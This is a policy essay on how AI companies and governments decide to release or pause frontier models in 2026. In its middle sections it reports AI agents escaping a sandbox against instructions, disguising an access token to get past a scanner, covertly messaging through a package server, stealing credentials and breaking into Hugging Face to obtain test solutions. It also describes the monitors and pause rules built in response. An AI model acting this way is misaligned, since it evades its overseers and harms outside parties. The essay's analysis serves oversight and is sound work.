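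OpenAI's conclusion about Astra was reasonable. OpenAI hosted the model on computers it controlled, several layers of protection restricted strangers' access to the dangerous skills, and the company could tighten any of those protections later. But it is hard to say what evidence would have led OpenAI to the opposite conclusion. The company could fix this with little effort by writing down, before the final tests, which results would make it delay. It already has to record the conditions that would invalidate its justification, so it could also publish the ones that wouldn't help an attacker.

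### An unsigned decision

The September 1 announcement uses "we" throughout, as does the safety overview that OpenAI published on release day. The system card is slightly more informative because it refers to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and to "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. So Altman either made the decision or chose the person who did, but the public documents don't show which.

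OpenAI's system cards also don't reveal whether the advisers were unanimous, since the wording would be the same if they had split evenly. OpenAI published nothing like the FDA's record of its officials' dispute over eteplirsen. Its framework requires the company to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Outsiders get the company's overall case for release, which naturally focuses on why the release was right.

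Altman spoke personally about slowing Astra down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him writing on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. If he had signed a similar statement with the release, explaining which risks he accepted and why, it would have been much easier to hold him to his reasons later.

If a company publishes the name of the person who signs a release, that person might receive threats, especially after an accident, and a collective failure can look like one person's fault. A company could deal with the first problem by giving the name to a regulator and publishing only the role. The second is harder to avoid, but under the present arrangement everyone involved can avoid blame by saying that "leadership" decided.

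### One signature or several

A single signatory can act quickly, without waiting for a committee to meet. This matters in an emergency, for example when a tester discovers on a Friday evening that a model is attacking real computers. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for such emergencies, and its rule against filibusters stops a divided group from holding up an urgent decision.

Speed matters much more for stopping a model than for releasing one. A company can nearly always wait another day to launch a product, so it would be consistent to let any one of several people stop a release but require more than one to approve it.

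The other argument for a single signatory is responsibility. If five people sign, each may assume that somebody else read a difficult appendix. Someone who signs alone has a strong reason to read it, or at least to question the person who wrote it.

But one person's mistakes also go uncorrected. For example, a signatory might wrongly approve 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10 percent of safe ones. If a second person with the same error rates must also sign, and the two err independently, only 4 percent of dangerous models will get both signatures (0.2 × 0.2). The second signature also raises the share of safe models refused from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

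| Arrangement | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One signatory | 20% | 10% |
| Two who err independently | 4% | 19% |
| Two who make identical mistakes | 20% | 10% |

The last row is the worrying one because two executives who read the same summary, talk to the same colleagues and want the same launch date may make nearly the same mistakes, in which case the second signature adds little. Anthropic's two signatories are better than one, but both work for the company. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would probably bring a more independent view, but under the normal process they hear about the decision after the two signatories have made it.

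### Pressure on the people who sign

OpenAI cleared Astra in a week when it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. A chief executive in that position has to answer to both, and would find it difficult to justify a long delay to a flagship model to investors.

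Customers put pressure on companies too, as well as investors. In the same week Anthropic released updated models meant to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Customers dislike a model that refuses legitimate work, and stronger safeguards tend to cause more of these refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol, but the share of harmless requests it blocked also rose, from 1 percent to 4.7 percent. A safety officer may think this an excellent trade-off while a sales manager with a laboratory as a client may disagree, and both can take their case to the chief executive.

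Competition makes it harder for executives to hold back a release. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) argues that they fear losing their lead if they show restraint. Its example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which cut its use of Anthropic's models. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks. An executive who sees this learns that a refusal may lose the company a customer without stopping that customer from getting the technology elsewhere.

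Some employees think this reasoning has gone too far. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. In a second Fortune article (2026), another researcher, Marks, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks also said that the most senior employees are the most concerned.

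If Marks is right, the people who sign a release may understand the danger, contrary to the usual picture of worried engineers and complacent bosses. They may still approve the release because they believe a more careless company would otherwise take the lead. Group loyalty strengthens that belief. People who joined a company because they trusted it to be the careful one will find it hard to conclude that it should not release its next model, and their colleagues are unlikely to encourage them to, so a dangerous release can be approved without anyone suppressing a warning.

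Advisers may also depend on the person they advise. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group need the leadership to reappoint them each year, even if they have repeatedly opposed launches. At Meta, the director who carries out the risk assessments works under the officer who approves the launch. There is no public evidence that either company has punished an adviser for caution, but advisers can see the possibility without being told.

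The Astra case shows that a company can hold back a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and restricted its most marketable cyber skills, while preparing to go public. It may also have had a financial reason to be careful, since another incident like the Hugging Face break-in could have been ruinous if it happened shortly before a share sale. That reason is strongest for accidents that would quickly be traced to the company, and much weaker for harms that appear years later or can't be traced to a particular model.

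### The employees' doubts

Researchers at the leading companies were already uneasy in the summer. A source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern" among them, and that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader change in how the laboratories thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

By November the doubts extended to whether companies should release their next models at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted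 training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Neither company promised to withhold a particular model or said how much staff disagreement would be enough to stop a release.

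It's hard to know how much weight to give the report. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small part of two large workforces, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. But these people have seen the models, which outsiders haven't, and they have little to gain financially from saying that their employer's next product is too dangerous to sell.

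The approval process could make better use of what a model's testers know. Anthropic already sends internal feedback on its Risk Reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. It could also ask everyone who tested a model whether they would release it, and publish the count. The signatories could still overrule the majority, but they would know that the public would find out. A vote would be a bad way to make the decision, since most employees see only part of the evidence, but a sudden rise in objectors would be a useful warning.

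Anthropic's point about internal models exposes a gap in any process that focuses on release. If a company never sells its strongest model, nobody has to sign for its launch, even though thousands of employees may rely on it every day. Anthropic was already using an unreleased model, called Model 2 in its August report, "heavily" for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many experimental versions it routinely trains. So it would be wrong to assume that Anthropic was holding Model 2 back because it considered the model too dangerous.

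OpenAI and Anthropic both have some rules for developing models and using them internally. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it tested Astra's behaviour before letting staff use it widely as a coding agent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions as well as deployments. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Employees could keep using the model during that time, and the 30 days don't start until someone at Anthropic makes that judgment.

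## Dangers that no threshold anticipated

Staff often use a new model for weeks before anyone has to approve its release, so they may be the first to see it do something that no rule covers. This happened twice at OpenAI in the spring and summer of 2026. The company's thresholds described what a model could help an attacker do, but both times the problem was that models did things nobody had asked for. At Anthropic, a model turned out to have a dangerous ability for which the company's policy had no threshold.

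### The model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what happened when staff began using it on a limited basis.

Earlier models had given up when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model runs code, but this one often looked for a way out. In one test it found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission,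 but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later. It openly explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Software that checks one action at a time could easily miss such a plan, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

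OpenAI paused access to the model. Its account does not identify who noticed the failures or who ordered the pause, and it cites no provision of the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 framework lists "undermining safeguards" among the dangers that OpenAI studies but has set no threshold for, so OpenAI had foreseen the general problem but had not decided what would trigger a response. Whoever stopped the model presumably relied on managers' ordinary authority over their company's software.

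OpenAI staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be evading a restriction. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything it missed to be low severity. A stricter judge might have given a higher rating to one miss, a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out.

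OpenAI then restored limited access. The monitor can now pause a session automatically, but the user decides whether to let the model continue. The user is waiting for the work and may be tired of interruptions. For security alerts, it would be better to have a colleague with no stake in the task decide.

OpenAI reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. On the same day, its investigators found evidence that agents in its cyber tests had broken into another company.

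### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were AI models with tools, working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the damage came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this research model for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release it. Sol also took part.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. But they could reach Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, and they used it as a message board to share discoveries and stolen credentials. Their main aim was to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the solutions.

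OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in, as OpenAI describes in its technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not have to stop the test |
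| July 5 | An administrator-level break-in at Artifactory, after it crashed | Staff took it offline and revoked credentials, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet on July 8, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

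The decision on June 27 is the most instructive. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had correctly traced the activity to its source. But agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so the scanning could look like an overeager attempt at the assigned task. The capability thresholds didn't help either, because Sol was already rated High for cyber capability, and further proof that it could hack would not have helped anyone decide whether to stop the test.

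The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the blog post OpenAI published the same day says "should". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the report for including almost none of the employees' reasoning. The omission makes it hard to tell whether the on-call staff lacked information, lacked authority or simply weren't worried, and each problem would need a different remedy.

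### What the framework required in August

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer. Some press coverage attributed the stoppages to the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt work on Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown on Astra. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level.

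That explanation doesn't fit the two-week pause very well. On August 18 OpenAI described this pause in the past tense, so it had probably begun by August 4. The company decided only on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI also said later that it paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen the training systems. The table separates what the framework required from what OpenAI seems to have chosen.

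| What OpenAI did | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, straight after the incident | No |
| Shut down the research model behind the break-in, by July 25 | No |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release | Probably not, given the dates |
| Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, from August 7 | Partly, since OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical |
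| Held its largest planned training run until August 28 | Arguably, because the run was for a future version of Astra |
| Required monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above | No, since Sol was rated High |

OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra certainly influenced the safeguards, but several came too early for it to be the main cause.

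The distinction matters most in deciding when a pause ends. If a written rule requires a pause, outsiders can at least ask whether the company has met the rule's conditions. When OpenAI restarted its largest run, it said new safety and security requirements were in place, but it had written them during the pause. In mid-August, nobody outside the company could have predicted whether the run would resume in a week or a year.

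OpenAI lost training time because of these choices, and it estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Forlini, the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for use in defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

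The rest of the card supports the footnote. Anthropic assessed the model for the four dangers in its policy and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Cyberattacks were not among the four, so the policy gave Anthropic no reason to withhold the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. In its notes on that version, Anthropic explained that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic used the same freedom when it restricted Mythos Preview. It had also done so in February, when early signs of strong abilities worried it enough that it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It had never done such a review before.

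The public restriction ended in a similarly informal way. In June Anthropic released a newer model to the public as Fable 5, which blocks work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for trusted partners. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, explained in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company felt "more confident" in its guardrails. That confidence may well have been justified, but Anthropic does not appear to have published beforehand what the guardrails had to achieve.

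A restricted release can also make it unclear when a company has to disclose risks. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong critique, argues that partners had the model well before April 7, when Anthropic published the risk analysis that its policy required. It anticipates that Anthropic will say early access for a few partners was not a public deployment, and calls that distinction unprincipled. The timing matters because some of the partners' staff could have been using a powerful model before the public knew its risks.

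Three months after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still had no threshold for cyberattacks, although it was the fifth version that year. In August, Axios reported that the company was working on new benchmarks for cyber capability. Until those lead to a threshold, withholding the next model like Mythos will again depend on individual judgment.

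### Rules for surprises

On August 7, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while it was still unsure what the model could do. It could prepare for unforeseen dangers in a similar way, by creating a provisional category for worrying behaviour that fits no threshold. A safety officer might put a model in this category for 14 days, during which staff could run it only in isolation. By the end, someone would have to apply an existing threshold, write a new one or explain in writing why neither was necessary. The deadline would make the category more useful than a list of dangers to study.

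A provisional category helps only if someone notices the behaviour. Most tests check whether a model can do a particular thing, so companies also need open-ended testing, in which people and software search long sessions for anything strange. OpenAI now plans audits to find failures that its existing tests miss. Limited internal use serves the same purpose if someone is watching, and is how OpenAI discovered the long-running model's behaviour.

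Open-ended testing is hard to evaluate because nobody knows how many problems it missed. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so this is better evidence that it would catch a similar incident than that it would catch a new kind of problem.

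Thresholds could also expire after perhaps a year unless the company renews them. If an expired threshold no longer applied, a company could escape it by forgetting to renew it. It would be safer to treat every new model as having crossed the expired threshold until somebody updates that threshold. Product managers, who normally have little reason to care about threshold reviews, would then want them finished on time.

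Revising a policy often does not guarantee that a company will fill the important gap in it, as Anthropic's five versions show. A company could start each review by listing the occasions when it stopped or restricted a model without a rule requiring it to, then ask whether it should write one. In 2026, this would have put cyberattacks at the top of Anthropic's agenda.

### Pausing by default

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, introduced in August, is a general duty to pause when behaviour is unexplained. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

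On June 27, the on-call staff considered whether they had to stop the test and decided they did not. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so the staff would have had to show that nothing was wrong. They probably couldn't have, because they had already confirmed that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network. Thiokol's managers faced the reverse the night before the Challenger launch, when the burden of proof was on whoever wanted to stop.

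An example with invented numbers shows how much work time the rule could take up. Suppose a company gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which 5 are real, and staff can clear 75 of the 95 false ones within half an hour. The rule then causes 20 unnecessary pauses. If each lasts 8 hours, the company loses 160 hours of work. Suppose also that, without the rule, staff would have recognised only 2 of the 5 real intrusions in time. The rule stops the other 3, which works out to about 53 lost hours for each. The Hugging Face incident contributed to a two-week pause (336 hours) in training on OpenAI's main models, so the rule looks well worth the lost time.

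That calculation changes if the monitor raises far more false alarms. Researchers whose work keeps stopping will ask for a less sensitive monitor, and they will sometimes be right. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt less. Whoever makes such adjustments decides how often the default applies, so they shouldn't be someone whose experiments the default delays.

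The rule also leaves unclear what counts as a false alert. A tired responder could have called the June 27 alert false, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things. OpenAI could fix this by specifying that an alert is false only if the behaviour did not happen or somebody had authorised it.

Half an hour may also be too long. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after the monitor finds a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the activity. During the July incident, an agent that had hesitated over an attack went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is building a system to end a test if nobody responds to the alert, and its eventual goal is for severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown.

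Developers also need a default for restarting a paused activity. In July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding the Artifactory break-in, before the people in charge understood how the agents had been cooperating. The company has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart. A sensible default would keep the activity paused until someone outside the experiment can explain what went wrong.

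### If the people in charge don't want to stop

Discretion to stop a model is of little use if the people who hold it would rather continue. Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic decided its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and OpenAI announced a pause the following Tuesday. Models from both companies had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, although Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake. The companies may have had good reasons to act differently, but outsiders had no common standard for judging either decision.

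OpenAI also had reasons to pause that may not recur. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Freedman considered the effort legitimate but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more hopeful and thought the pause could be a guide for handling later safety concerns.

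This is a good objection, but it applies equally to written rules that a company can rewrite, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. Williams and Freund thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it would not follow.

Willingness to stop a test is not enough either. The on-call staff on June 27 may have been willing to stop the test if they had understood what they were seeing. There is no public evidence that they were protecting a launch date, and the research model was never going to be a product.

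A default to pause helps with both problems because it changes what happens when people do nothing. Under ordinary discretion, a busy or reluctant employee can keep the model running by ignoring an alert. The 30-minute rule requires the employee to declare the alert false to keep it running, and they may have to defend that claim later. A chief executive could still abolish the rule, but colleagues would be much more likely to notice.

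Defaults help less with a decision like the one on Mythos Preview. The model triggered no warning and met every requirement in the policy, so somebody had to choose to keep a valuable product off the market. Executives are more likely to make that choice if they expect their rivals to do the same. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, and notes that agreement might be difficult. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that voluntary restraint by one company would not be enough and that governments had to intervene.

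## Government testing before release

Companies voluntarily give government testers in the United States and Britain access to some frontier models before public release. The testers can examine a model far more closely than readers of its system card can, but they have little power if they object to what they find. The June 2026 executive order added a classified cyber test and a review period in the United States, but the company still authorises the release.

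### What the testers see

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. CAISI has since renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

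Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none. This avoids the problem OpenAI had in Astra's biology tests, where refusals hid part of the model's knowledge. But testing such a version shows only what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard. To judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place, testers also have to attack the finished product. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI let CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for weaknesses in their safeguards, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

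Evaluators from other American agencies can join CAISI's tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This should let weapons specialists use knowledge they could not share with a company.

ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on the model six days after Anthropic announced it. The same article quotes Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the institute, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but companies can still decide whether to submit their models for testing.

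The table compares the two institutes with the process in the executive order.

| | CAISI | AISI | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tests? | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | AISI | Officials from several agencies, including the NSA |
| Who gets the results? | The developer and other agencies | The developer, the government and often the public | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
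| Can the testers block a release? | No | No | No |

### What a finding can change

A government finding can still affect a release, because a company that learns of a flaw in its safeguards may fix it before launch. Ignoring a serious warning would also be risky once several agencies knew about it. But the company decides whether to act, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

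Testers who choose their own tests can find behavior that the company's tests missed. On September 28, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of how Astra behaved in simulations, 25 days after OpenAI released the model. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In OpenAI's own test with a forbidden target, Astra had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations, but anyone who had read only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra was the better behaved model. AISI's evaluation came too late to influence the launch, though it could still affect later safeguards and customers' choices.

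Publishing test results matters more when testers can't block a release, because embarrassment is one of the few penalties available. The two countries' practices on this have diverged. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. CAISI can still warn a company privately, but outsiders will have trouble finding out whether the company acted on the warning.

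Budgets limit what any tester can find. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which AISI warned that a model's measured cyber risk depends on how much computing power testers use. A government that tests on a small budget may therefore judge a model safe when a well-funded attacker could use it to do serious damage.

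Some misuse also begins only after release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that checks before deployment cannot fully prevent the creation of AI-generated images of child abuse, particularly when offenders run open-weight models on their own machines. Testing also has dangers. AISI published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during one of its cyber tests, and it tightened its security afterwards.

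Britain may eventually make testing compulsory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation.

### Section 3 of the executive order

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that while the White House was planning its order, some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but not the power to block them. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, largely follows that design. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for sharing models, in consultation with other officials.

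Under the White House order, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials before setting the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director does not need their agreement, and does not have to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work, although the officials designing the overall process must consult it.

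The wording leaves unclear who decides whether a particular model qualifies. Grammatically, it only has the director set the threshold. A separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, but doesn't name the official who would answer. The most likely reading is that the director decides both, but another agency that disagreed about a particular model could find some support in the text.

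The government has up to 30 days to review the model before the trusted partners get it, so the public may wait considerably longer. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14.

Thirty days is not much time for a hard case. OpenAI took 25 days to settle Astra's cyber rating, and its staff already knew the model and the company's testing tools. Ninety days would have made it easier to reach a careful answer, but would also have delayed companies that release new models every few months.

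Section 3 ends with a statement that it authorises no mandatory licensing. The statement limits only what officials can do under that section, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls ten days later to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Where the director's judgment begins

Running a benchmark can be fairly mechanical. Testers give every model the same tasks and tools, count the successes and compare the total with a threshold. But the director has to choose the threshold first, and the test conditions can determine whether a model scores above or below it.

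Suppose the threshold is 60, and a new model scores 52 when testers spend $1,000 of computing power on each task and 67 when they spend $10,000. If the benchmark's rules don't fix a budget, the official who chooses one effectively decides whether to designate the model. The larger budget is probably the better guide, because a hostile government could easily afford it, but there might not be enough money or time to test every model properly that way.

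The order also requires a threshold but does not require the director to designate every model above it and no model below it. A director who believed that a model scoring 58 was unusually good at attacking power stations could probably designate it anyway. So the threshold may be only a starting point for individual judgment, much as OpenAI's indicative thresholds are for its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI publishes many of its thresholds and scores, so outsiders can see when its judgment departs from them.

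An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, public or classified, should serve only as a screen, followed by fuller tests of dangerous capabilities and a check on the company's release plans. This is sensible, because a benchmark of hacking tasks can pick out models that deserve a closer look but can't show whether a company's filters work or whether the company plans to publish the weights. The order puts all its emphasis on picking out models and has no procedure for what should follow if the closer look finds problems.

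### The unpublished framework

The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework but refused to publish it, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks and court papers. On August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Sources told Axios that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) much the same.

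"State-of-the-art" is an odd term for a danger because it compares a model with its rivals, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model. A model that could break into a hospital network might be state-of-the-art in August and ordinary by December, but still just as dangerous to the hospital. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem in some of their thresholds by comparing models with the tools available in a fixed year. The NSA's classified threshold might also be fixed, but outsiders don't know how it relates to the framework's definition.

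The framework also leaves out open-weight models. A voluntary process was never likely to attract the Chinese companies that make the best of them. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But the exclusion also covers American open-weight developers, who may well care about the government's favor. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

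For closed models, Axios' sources said the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit employees' access during the review. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form, which makes the results more relevant but leaves companies less time to fix whatever the testers find.

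Even the companies covered by the framework may struggle to follow it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reported that officials showed the companies the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially working from memory. Companies that have to recall undefined phrases from a meeting get little of the advance guidance that a written rule should give. The final text also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

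Companies that were not at the meeting know even less. Semafor reported concern in the industry that these companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

Secrecy also creates a problem for Britain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that let it report on Mythos within a week.

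### What should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark's questions. Keeping them secret makes the test harder to train for, and publishing some of them might reveal how to attack real systems.

Hiding the threshold has a smaller benefit, which probably shrinks over time. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, which closely tracks the government's, and believes the threshold lies between 40 and 80 on it. If the company submits a model that scores 60 and learns whether the government designates it, the range halves to 20 points. Two more well-chosen models would narrow it to 5. The company could then try to keep its next model just under the threshold. Few companies have enough models to do this quickly, but the order also lets officials share their assessments with developers, which would make it easier. Officials could change the threshold occasionally, but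 they would then find it harder to show that they had treated every company alike.

The main drawback of secrecy is that if the NSA designated one company's model and spared a rival's, outsiders could not tell whether the models differed or officials favoured one company. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model early but refuses the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, though under the present arrangement there might be none even if it had. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also raised concerns, telling Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

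Publishing a list of designations would give only limited evidence of whether the NSA treats companies fairly. Suppose the NSA reviews six models from each of two companies, and designates five of the first company's and two of the second's. Even if seven of the twelve models deserved designation and chance alone decided which company had made them, the first company would have made five or more of the seven about 12 percent of the time. To distinguish bias from chance, someone has to see the scores and the test conditions. An outsider with a security clearance could do this, so the benchmark wouldn't have to be published.

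The government has much less reason to hide the procedure than the classified benchmark or threshold, because an attacker gains little from knowing how a company asks for a review, how long each stage takes or what "state-of-the-art" means. On September 1, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text. Its *Complaint* (2026) left out the benchmark and threshold and requested only the procedure, the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing partners. It quoted a White House official who in August had seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified, but who added that this did not mean officials were "going to broadcast" it to everyone. Later in September, Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had also asked the White House to publish the framework.

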